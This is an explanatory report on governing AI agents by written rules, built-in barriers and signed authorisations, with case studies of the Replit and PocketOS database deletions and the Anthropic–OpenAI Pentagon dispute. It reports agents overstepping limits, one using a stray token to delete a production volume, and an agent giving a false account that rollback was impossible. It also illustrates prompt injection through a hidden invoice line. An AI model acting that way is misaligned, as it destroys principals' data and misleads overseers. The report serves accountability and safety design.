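# Governing what AI systems do: policy, architecture and cryptographic proof of authorisation

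## The three modes, and what it takes to hold someone to account

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. It can send a message, run a command on a server, place an order or move money. It acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, and uses a credential, which is a key, password or token that another computer system accepts as permission to act. Governing an agent means deciding which of its possible actions to allow, enforcing that decision, and establishing afterwards who is accountable for the result.

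Much of the difficulty comes from the gap between what an agent can do and what it may do. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci and Lu), an early draft from an industry group that writes digital identity standards, distinguishes the ability to act from the legitimate right to act. Among people, rules and professional norms maintain that distinction. An accountant who knows the combination of the safe understands that this does not give them the right to empty it. In software, someone has to build the distinction in, and where the controls are missing, systems act up to the limits of what they can do. Bucci and Lu also hold that an automated system has no authority of its own and exercises only what someone has delegated to it, which is usually only part of what that person or organisation holds.

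There are three broad modes of keeping an agent inside that authority. Policy mode governs an action by a rule (an instruction, a usage policy, a contract, a law) that the actor can break. Architecture mode governs an action by building the system so that the agent cannot carry it out. Proof of authorisation is a cryptographically signed record that a named party permitted an action within stated limits. Those limits, such as an amount, a recipient or an expiry time, are called its constraints.

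### One clinic, three ways to limit a payment

Suppose a small clinic lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by e-mail, matches each with an order and sends a transfer through the bank's programming interface. The manager wants to control large payments.

She can tell the agent in its instructions never to pay more than 500 euros. She can have the bank open a separate account that rejects any transfer above that amount, and give the agent the credential for that account alone. Or she can sign a permission for each payment, stating the supplier, account number, amount and expiry date.

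| | Before the payment | During the payment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: a sentence in the agent's instructions | Tells the agent what the manager wants | Nothing outside the agent stops a breach | Gives a standard for judging the payment |
| Architecture: a limit at the bank | Someone sets the limit in the bank's software | The bank's software rejects a larger transfer | Leaves no forbidden payment to explain, and little evidence about the permitted ones |
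| Proof of authorisation: a signed permission | A named person commits to one payment and its limits | Stops nothing unless the bank demands a valid permission | Lets an outsider verify which key approved what |

Now an invoice for 4,800 euros arrives. Someone has used a hidden line in it to tell the agent that the manager has already approved payment to a new account number. This is prompt injection, which means putting text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows someone else's instructions.

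If the written rule is the only safeguard, the outcome depends on whether the agent's model gives more weight to the manager's sentence than to the attacker's. It may well do so, but nothing guarantees it. Written rules can also fail without an attacker, as in the Replit and PocketOS incidents, where agents deleted databases despite written instructions.

With the limit at the bank, the 4,800-euro transfer fails however the agent interpreted the hidden line. But the limit is too broad a barrier because it applies only to the size of each transfer, so ten transfers of 480 euros would go through, as would a false invoice for 450. It may also be absent where the clinic needs it, for instance if the agent also holds a company credit card for online orders. And it blocks the genuine 4,800-euro bill for a vaccine refrigerator, so the manager has to pay by hand or ask the bank to raise the limit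 temporarily.

If the bank insists on a signed permission, the hidden line achieves nothing on its own, because the attacker cannot produce the manager's signature. But the manager may sign the false payment herself at the end of a day with forty approval requests, and her signature would be valid. Bucci and Lu describe this risk as automation bias, where reviewers question a system's recommendations less when its output is complex, fast or high in volume.

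### Code as a regulator

The idea that design can govern conduct much as law does is older than AI agents. In *The Law of the Horse*, an essay on what the internet could teach lawyers, Lessig (1999) identified four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. He used "architecture" to mean the physical world as people find it and, online, the hardware and software, which he called code. The four constraints take effect at different times. Law threatens punishment after a breach, whereas a brick wall stops people as they try to walk through it, so no later penalty is needed.

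The line between policy mode and architecture mode is essentially this one, though agents complicate it. Lessig noted that norms work partly by being internalised, before anyone acts. A sentence in a prompt is arguably more like an internalised norm than a law, because the model faces no punishment and complies because of its training. The threat of punishment still works on the people and companies around the agent, which is one reason contracts and statutes belong in policy mode too.

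Law can also act through the other constraints. In Lessig's example, a government that wants less smoking can ban it, tax cigarettes, pay for advertisements to change the norm, or make manufacturers reduce the nicotine, which changes the "code" of the cigarette. A legislature can likewise require a company to build a limit or a log into its product.

In the magazine essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig argued that people choose how code regulates, so leaving that choice to programmers lets them choose the values too. In the clinic, somebody chose the 500-euro limit and somebody at the bank entered it, but a supplier whose payment fails sees only an error message. A barrier can therefore hide a decision more thoroughly than a written rule does, so architecture mode needs its own record of who set each limit and why.

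*Regulation by Software*, a law-journal note replying to Lessig, objects that programs are far more intricate and fragile than anything made of concrete, since a program, unlike a highway, can be hacked into destroying itself. The objection seems right, and it qualifies the definition given above. Saying that an agent has no way to carry out an action means only that it has none with these credentials, on these routes, as long as the code has no exploitable flaw.

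### Least privilege and complete mediation

Computer scientists had by then spent decades working out how to build such barriers. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the classic paper on the subject, set out eight design principles for systems that several people share. Two of these principles recur throughout the debate about agents.

Least privilege means that every program and every user has only the privileges the job requires. The main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. Also, if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. The clinic's agent does not need the payroll account, so it should not hold that account's credential.

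Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers tend to make exceptions. This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Reusing the result of an earlier check is risky, because someone may have changed the permission since then. The component that makes these checks is the enforcement point. Every attempted action must pass through it, and it can block the action.

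Some of the other principles also apply to the clinic. Fail-safe defaults means listing what the system permits and refusing the rest. A mistake in that list tends to block something legitimate, and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly without anyone noticing. Separation of privilege means requiring more than one key, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. A payment that needs both the agent's credential and the manager's signature follows this principle.

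Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives authorisations a "principal" and describe it as the unit of accountability in a computer system. They would call the agent's own account a principal. Here the word means the person or organisation behind the agent, but their point about accountability still applies. If the agent logs in at the bank with the manager's password, the bank's records contain a single identity for both of them, and nobody can later tell from those records alone which of them acted.

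They also warned that safeguards a user can deliberately bypass are often useful for preventing mistakes but give little protection against someone trying to get round them. A sentence in a prompt is a safeguard of this kind. The clinic should include one because it probably reduces the number of oversized payments, but it is no defence against the forged invoice. The two authors admitted that proper barriers have a weakness too. Their aim is to prevent all unauthorised use, so to prove success a designer would have to show that someone had thought of every possible threat.

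### Two meanings of "policy"

Engineers use the word "policy" for something this report calls architecture mode. The bank's software may contain a file named "policy" with the line "maximum transfer: 500 EUR". A program reads the line at each transfer and rejects anything larger. The same words in the agent's prompt are policy mode, because the agent reads them and then does whatever its model produces. A rule is policy mode if the payment goes through when the agent disregards it, however formal the rule's notation.

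Bucci and Lu divide the process into policy, which sets the conditions; evaluation, which determines whether a request meets them; and enforcement, which stops requests that do not. They consider it a common governance failure to assume that a system will always enforce the policy rules in its configuration.

The developer of the clinic's agent adds a function that compares each amount with 500 before it calls the bank. The rule is now machine-readable, and it runs every time the agent uses its payment tool. But the agent can also write and run its own programs and open the file that holds the bank credential, so it can still break the rule by calling the bank directly. If the developer moves the credential into the checking component, where the agent cannot read it, the same code becomes an enforcement point.

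Bucci and Lu want an enforcement point to check permission at the moment of action, because the manager may have withdrawn the permission since she granted it. They also want the enforcement point to refuse the action whenever the system cannot complete the check, for example during a network outage. Even then, a withdrawal of permission and a payment can be in transit at the same time, so someone has to decide in advance which prevails.

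Not every rule can make this move. "Pay only for goods the clinic needs" requires judgement, and anyone who translates it into machine conditions will lose part of it. Saltzer and Schroeder called rules of this sort "prescripts". People must follow a prescript before they gain access, and it leaves room for human judgement about whether the access is necessary. Policy mode is a weak barrier, but it can express purposes that no enforcement point can evaluate.

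### What a signature proves

Proof of authorisation depends on digital signatures, which rest on two pieces of mathematics. One is the hash function, which takes a file of any length and computes a short string of fixed length, called the hash or message digest. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a quite different one. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to construct two files with the same hash, so the hash serves as a fingerprint of the file.

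The other is the key pair, two mathematically related values. The owner keeps the private key secret and can share the public key with anyone. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), issued by the US standards agency for federal use, specifies that only the holder of the private key can create a signature, and anyone with the public key can verify it.

For one of the clinic's payments the procedure runs as follows.

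1. The manager's phone writes the permission as text: this agent, this supplier, this account number, 480 euros, this invoice, valid until Friday. Call the text *m*.
2. The phone computes the hash, *h* = H(*m*).
3. It computes the signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *h*), and attaches it to the text.
4. The agent sends *m* and *s* to the bank together with the transfer.
5. The bank computes H(*m*) afresh from the text it received and runs Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*), which returns yes or no.

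If anyone along the way changes 480 to 4,800 in the text, the bank gets a different hash and the verification fails. Even if verification succeeds, the bank must compare the transfer with the text, since the agent could attach a valid permission for 480 euros to a request for 4,800. It must also record which permissions have already been used, or the agent could present the same one twice.

NIST's *Digital Signatures*, an overview page, lists two assurances that a signature gives: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody modified it afterwards. The standard adds that, in a dispute, the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence that the signatory produced it, a property called non-repudiation. A line in the clinic's own database that reads "approved by manager" is weaker evidence, because the clinic's system administrator could have typed it.

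All of this holds only while the private key stays secret, as NIST says. NIST also warns that conforming to the standard does not make a particular implementation, or the system around it, secure. A signature proves only that this key signed these bytes. Showing that the manager signed them also requires a register that ties the key to her and grounds for believing that nobody else could use it. If someone has stored her private key on the server where the agent runs, for convenience, the agent can sign its own permissions and every one will pass verification.

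A signature also does not prove that the manager read or understood the text, or that she had the right to permit the payment. A receptionist with a registered key can produce a valid signature for a purchase that only the clinic's board may approve. Bucci and Lu point out that a valid delegation does not by itself confirm that the requested action is appropriate under current conditions. For example, the supplier may have gone bankrupt since Monday.

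Hashes can also make a log tamper-evident, so that people can detect later changes or deletions. In a common design, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every link that follows. A determined administrator could recompute the whole chain, so somebody outside the organisation should hold a copy of the latest hash. Saltzer and Schroeder considered reliable records of a breach as a substitute for prevention, and compared them to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where the thief gets in but the owner will know. They found the approach rare in computing because a clever intruder could undo the traces. Chained hashes with an outside copy solve much of that problem, but they cannot reveal an action that nobody logged.

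### Who answers to whom

A record is useful only if someone has to answer for what is in it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European Union governance, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum could be a superior, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a professional body. It can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

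The definition is deliberately narrow, and it excludes transparency and control, which people often offer in place of accountability. A clinic that publishes its payment log is transparent and gives a forum useful material, but nobody has to scrutinise the log and the clinic need not reply to anyone. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, and other forms, such as an order or a barrier, do not in themselves make anybody explain anything. The bank's limit is control in this sense. It may prevent the loss altogether, which is better than a good inquiry into the loss, but it does not make anyone answerable. Scholars dispute whether consequences are essential. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of them, since that separates being answerable from volunteering information.

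Actors in this account are individuals or organisations. An agent can generate a fluent explanation of why it paid the false invoice, but a fine or a dismissal has no effect on it. Somebody behind the agent therefore has to answer, and that could be the manager, the clinic, the company that sold the agent, the company that trained the model, or perhaps the bank. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or the person at the top, or any member it picks, or each person according to their own contribution. Bovens considers the last approach morally far more adequate, but it requires detailed evidence about who did what. A forum that has only a bank statement will tend to hold the clinic liable as a whole, which may be enough for a supplier that only wants its money.

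Bovens sorts accountability arrangements by asking to whom the account is due, who owes it, about what conduct, and why the actor has to give it. Adapted to agents, these become four questions for any case:

- **Who acted?** Which agent carried out the action, and with which credential. This has to stand apart from the next question, because the thing that acts is not the party that can answer.
- **Who permitted it?** Whose authority the agent used, and whether that party had it to give. The grant is usually the reason why someone owes an explanation.
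- **Within what limits?** Without a stated amount, recipient, purpose or period, a forum has nothing to measure the conduct against.
- **Who can check?** Which outsider can verify the other answers without taking the word of the party under scrutiny.

A similar list appears in TechRadar's *Who's really behind the login?*, an opinion piece by a country manager at the identity company Digidentity, who has a stake in the subject. The five questions are who is acting, who authorised it, what the agent can do, under what constraints, and whether the authority is still valid. The last question is worth keeping as part of the limits. But the list omits the checker, and the five answers are of little use to a court if they all come from the clinic's own files.

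The clinic's written rule covers only the question about limits. The bank's limit also covers that question, and the bank can confirm it from outside, but nobody can say who approved a 450-euro payment beyond whoever gave the agent access. A signed permission can cover all four questions if the agent has its own credential and the register of keys is sound. None of these answers leads to a consequence by itself. If the manager's signature is on the 4,800-euro payment, her contract and the clinic's board determine whether she repays it, loses her job or faces no consequences, and a court might still hold the bank or the company that sold the agent liable for the loss.

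## Replit and PocketOS: written instructions and two deleted databases

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want, deleted a customer's live database after he told it to change nothing. In April 2026 an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, deleted the database holding its customers' bookings, again despite written rules. Both companies got their data back, although early reports described the losses as partly or wholly permanent.

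### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who sell software by subscription. He had spent nine days and more than a hundred hours building an app with Replit's agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Analytics India Magazine quotes a directive file for the agent that read "No more changes without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

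Replit apps at the time used one database for both development and live customer data (the "production" data). The agent had direct access to it, so it did not have to find a credential. SaaStr admits it never imagined the two would be the same. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran a database "push", a command that typically changes a database's tables to match the definitions in the program's code and can destroy data. The database accepted it like any other change made during development. The records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies disappeared.

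The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Analytics India Magazine's early report repeats that the deletion was irreversible. But Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, as his posts in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* show. SaaStr's later account also records a successful recovery. In SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Replit attributes the agent's claim to hallucination, meaning fluent but false output. Reports differ on whether to call the method a rollback, a backup or a manual recovery.

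The Stack is sceptical. It considers "production" too grand a word for a project Lemkin had put together quickly to test Replit, and notes that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The account of what happened before the deletion therefore rests largely on his posts and the agent's answers to him.

### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

The fullest account of the second incident comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote it on 25 April 2026, the day after the deletion, when he still believed that three months of data had gone. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool made by the company Anysphere, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Its databases were on Railway, a cloud provider. Crane describes the following sequence:

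1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, and ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It looked for another credential and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway's programming interface (API) a single request with the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the identifier of a volume, which is a unit of storage.
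4. Railway's software checked the token and deleted the volume immediately. The production database was on it, and the volume's backups disappeared as well.

The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody had asked for it. Crane gives the agent's instructions only as the agent quoted them afterwards. One, in capitals and with an expletive, was never to guess. Another was never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is the program developers use to track versions of their code. Crane says the quotations are consistent with Cursor's published system prompt and with his own project rules.

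On the Saturday morning, car-rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect vehicles. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

Articles based on Crane's first post stop there, but later statements confirm that Railway recovered the data. Crane said so on X, in a post that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say that the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives two days, which is roughly the time counted from the deletion. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database.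 Guardrails fix that*, also says that the customer is running again with all its data.

Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has configured any backups, and that the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Until someone at Railway intervened, Crane was in much the same position as if the backups had been lost.

### Why a written rule only lowers the odds

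A language model takes in one sequence of text, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the maker of the tool), the customer's rules, the conversation so far and the output of earlier commands. From this the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, one fragment is selected, and the process repeats. If the result has the form of a command, the surrounding program runs it.

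Developers train models to give rules in the prompt a lot of weight, so forbidding a command usually makes it much less likely. But the prompt cannot check a finished command against the rule and block it.

Even a small chance of failure matters when an agent works all day. Suppose an agent has probability *p* of breaking a rule in each situation where it might do so, and it faces *n* such situations, all independent. The chance of at least one violation is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were one in a thousand, an invented figure, and *n* were a thousand, that chance would be about 63 per cent. Independence is a strong assumption, since an agent that misreads a situation once may well misread it the same way again. Repeating the instruction may reduce *p*, but Lemkin's eleven warnings evidently did not reduce it to zero.

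A rule can also fail because the model does not connect it with the action it is taking. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, a rule about destructive commands might have had little influence, because wiping a test copy is often harmless. A long session probably makes this worse, since hours of other text also influence the model.

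The two incidents don't show how often such failures happen. Estimating that would require knowing how many agents worked under similar rules without causing trouble, and the news doesn't cover those sessions. Crane lists several other cases involving Cursor, including one in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. But Crane is an angry customer and chose which cases to include. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* describes a February 2026 preprint in which researchers from several American universities gave agents access to file systems, e-mail and other online accounts. They observed destructive system-level actions, disclosure of sensitive information and partial system takeovers. The test shows that agents can fail in these ways, but not how often they do.

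One of Crane's examples suggests that simply replacing rules with barriers is not enough, because barriers can also fail. Cursor's "Plan Mode" is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves. Crane writes that in December 2025, after an agent had deleted files and terminated running processes, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the tool enforced that restriction.

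### What each repair would have stopped

Replit and Railway both changed their products within days. The table applies the main repairs to both incidents.

| Repair | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases, with the agent confined to development | Stops the push from reaching live records | Not enough alone: PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token also worked on production |
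| A narrower token | Little effect, because the agent already had direct access to the database | Blocks the deletion if the token covers only domains, or only staging |
| Delayed deletion of a whole volume or database | No help with records that a command deletes inside a database | Railway still accepts the request, but Crane can cancel it for 48 hours |

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating the databases over a weekend, and Digital Watch Observatory's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the feature launched in beta. Replit's current user guide, *Development and production*, states that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent reads live data through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. This restriction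 is architecture mode, and it would have prevented the loss however the agent interpreted the freeze.

Agents still have some ways to reach live data. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the production one, including any made by an agent. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the last safeguard is the user's review of the warning. An app can also use an outside database whose connection details the user has added. The guide's promise covers only Replit's own production database, and an agent that can read the connection details of an outside database might be able to write to it.

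Replit has also improved recovery. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a continuous history of the production database that lets an owner restore the data as it stood at any second of the past seven days. Owners can turn this history off. Masad also promised a planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss the project without the agent touching code. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. It restrains the agent only while the user stays in that mode.

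At Railway, the most useful change was to a deletion command that had been more dangerous in one place than in another. If a customer deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying it. In the version of this process that Abdelwahab outlines, the software calculates a deletion time and schedules the volume for it. The same command through the API took effect immediately. Railway had documented the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread in its customer forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covers only the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident Railway gave the API the same delay, as a reply in another thread confirms, sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

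A 48-hour delay on deletions gives people time to reverse them if someone notices before it ends, but it does not stop an agent from breaking a rule. The delay would not have helped if the agent had used the same token to copy customer data somewhere else.

The two companies disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered four levels of access: tokens for a whole account, for one workspace or for one project (down to a single environment), and OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant an outside app selected permissions. The PocketOS token had account-wide access, the widest level. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious and tended to produce tokens with more access than the job required.

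Abdelwahab seems to be right that Crane could have had a narrower token. But the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work, and he mentions no limits on what they can do there. Crane needed to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the production system, a token restricted to that system might still have been able to delete its volumes. Crane's complaint is therefore right on that point, because he needed a token that could change domains and nothing else. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, applied to what a token can do as well as where it works.

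Railway also promotes a server that lets agents use short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, with no token stored on disk. This is safer as long as agents have no other means of access. An agent that finds an old token in a file can bypass the server, as the PocketOS agent bypassed the dashboard.

### Who was to blame

Crane blames Cursor and, even more, Railway. He describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing", and argues that enforcement must be built into the API, the token system and the code that carries out deletions. He also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. The same agent would answer a plain "are you sure?", because an API is designed to take commands from programs.

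Many online readers blamed Crane, a reaction Baba Aissa (2026) reports in the headline *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). Most often, they criticised him for giving an agent too much access to production. Others asked why he kept a powerful key in a stray file. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it" (quoted by Information Age).

He has a point about authority, because nobody gave the agent the right to use that token. Bucci and Lu's distinction between the ability to act and the right to act applies here. But the critics are right about ability. An agent that can read a computer's files effectively has every credential stored unprotected in them. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. That is believable, but it also shows how much depended on his knowledge of that token.

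His argument that enforcement belongs in the infrastructure is sound engineering, but it does not clear him of blame. He was responsible for PocketOS's own infrastructure decisions, including where it kept its tokens and whether it had a recent backup outside Railway. Railway could also have delayed the deletion, whoever sent it. Cooper's statement to ABC News, as Leib reports it, similarly spreads the blame. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, and acknowledged that it had reached an old interface that did not delay deletions.

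Cursor's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. Crane quotes Cursor documentation that describes guardrails that can stop commands before they alter production systems. If such a guardrail was active, it failed. If PocketOS had allowed the agent to run commands without approval, Crane bears some of the responsibility, but his post does not make this clear. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

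Railway's records would not have settled the matter either. Its API handled the request like one from any deployment script, because the token was valid and nothing in it identified the agent or the job it was meant for. Crane had intended the token only for domains, but that limit was not recorded anywhere. A forum in Bovens's sense, asking who permitted the deletion and within what limits, would have had to start from his account. In practice, the public on X served as the forum. It got explanations and repairs from Railway, but had no power to question Cursor or apportion the loss.

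### What an agent's "confession" is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this reply as an on-the-record, written admission. Fortune reports that Replit's agent gave Lemkin a similar reply, writing that it had panicked and calling the event "a catastrophic failure on my part".

A model that answers such a question is again producing likely text from what precedes it. It can draw on the transcript, so it may correctly describe which command it ran. But it has no separate record of why that command came out as the most likely one, so its explanation is new text written afterwards in reply to an angry user. Models also tend to go along with the way a question is framed, so an agent asked to account for its wrongdoing will probably admit to it.

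The PocketOS reply mixes several kinds of claim, and they deserve different degrees of trust:

- **The action.** The agent wrote that it had deleted a volume without being asked. Abdelwahab's account confirms the request and the command, so the claim is reliable, but because of Railway's evidence.
- **The rules.** The quotations suggest that the rules were in the agent's text when it answered. Anyone with the project files and the system prompt could check the wording.
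- **The breach.** The agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. This looks exaggerated, because the rule it quoted at greatest length is about git commands and the deletion was not one.
- **The reason.** The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging. That is plausible, but nothing outside the reply supports it.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also briefly warns readers to treat details from the chatbot with caution.

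The Replit agent claimed that rollback was impossible, which was easy to check and turned out to be false. Lemkin called this a lie, which would require the agent to have known better. SaaStr's own account gives a more ordinary explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Either way, people who quote the agent's admission of panic as fact are relying on a source that was wrong about something far simpler. Lemkin sensibly told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim before believing it.

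Better evidence would be Cursor's command log, the request as Railway received it, and the files that contained the token and the rules. The agent's own account is mainly useful for deciding what to look for in them.

### What the rules were still good for

The rules did not prevent either deletion, but they provide a standard for judging both. Without the freeze, the command that Replit's agent ran would have been one of many risky commands that week, and Lemkin could have complained only about poor design. The freeze let him also show that the agent had acted against an explicit instruction. Proving this requires the text of the instruction and the time he gave it, so publishing his full prompts would have strengthened his case.

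Rules can also apply to cases that their writers did not foresee. The git rule quoted by the PocketOS agent gives a forced push and a hard reset as examples, and its writer was evidently thinking of lost code. Read literally, the rule does not cover a request to a cloud provider. But hardly anyone who understands its purpose would conclude that deleting a customer's database was acceptable, and the agent itself applied the rule to the deletion in its reply afterwards. A filter that blocked those git commands would have stopped them more reliably than the rule, but it would have let the request to Railway through.

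## Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon: contract terms or control of the deployment

At Replit and PocketOS, people wrote rules for an agent. AI companies also write rules for their customers, and in early 2026 the United States military refused to accept two of Anthropic's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to prohibit their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the government announced its break with Anthropic. OpenAI claimed that its limits would be easier to enforce than Anthropic's.

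### From a contract clause to a blacklist

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the fullest public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

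That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". (The Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).) Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI creates capabilities that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

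Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts from December to early March. On 24 February the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable.

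Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, at 3:47 p.m., President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company under two procurement statutes. Yet the next morning Michael e-mailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

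### What each company relied on

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, published parts of it a day later and announced an amendment on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. The table compares OpenAI's account with what the California court found about Claude Gov.

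| | Anthropic: Claude Gov | OpenAI: agreement of 27 February, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Forbids lethal autonomous warfare | Forbids independent direction of such weapons where existing rules require human control |
| Surveillance | Forbids mass surveillance of Americans | Forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Control after delivery | Anthropic cannot alter the model or shut it down | OpenAI says it runs the safety software and can update it |
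| What the supplier can see | Neither the prompts nor their risk scores | OpenAI says it can verify compliance independently |

The District Court for the Northern District of California calls Anthropic's policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company has no technical means to enforce. Software in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. The company would probably learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

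Anthropic also trains its models to refuse certain requests. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) mentions refusals of tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and a "constitution" whose principles include respect for privacy. A trained refusal falls between policy and architecture. It works like a barrier for an official who receives one, because the official cannot simply overrule it. But training only makes refusal likely, so a differently worded request may succeed.

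OpenAI also wrote its limits into the contract, and says it controls the deployment as well. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the software that screens their use, and its employees with security clearances work alongside the government. If this works as OpenAI describes, part of its agreement belongs to architecture mode, where the design prevents the forbidden action.

### What OpenAI's clauses forbid

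OpenAI states three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". The restrictions in the contract language it has published are narrower. That language begins by allowing the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic had refused to accept this wording without its two exceptions.

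The weapons clause prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so its reach depends on those rules. The main one is DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version, which the contract cites, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires a legal review and rigorous testing under realistic conditions. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field, though the deputy secretary can waive that approval when the military need is urgent.

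Someone inside the department therefore decides how much human judgement is appropriate for each weapon. If they decide that a weapon may select and attack targets alone, the published clause does not seem to bar the use of OpenAI's models in it. Similarly, the clause on other high-stakes decisions covers only those that already require human approval.

OpenAI says the contract would hold the department to today's standards even if law or policy changed. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the date of the directive, but in a sentence about testing. The phrase on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so a lawyer for the department could read it as the policy in force when the weapon is used. Other parts of the contract may settle which policy applies.

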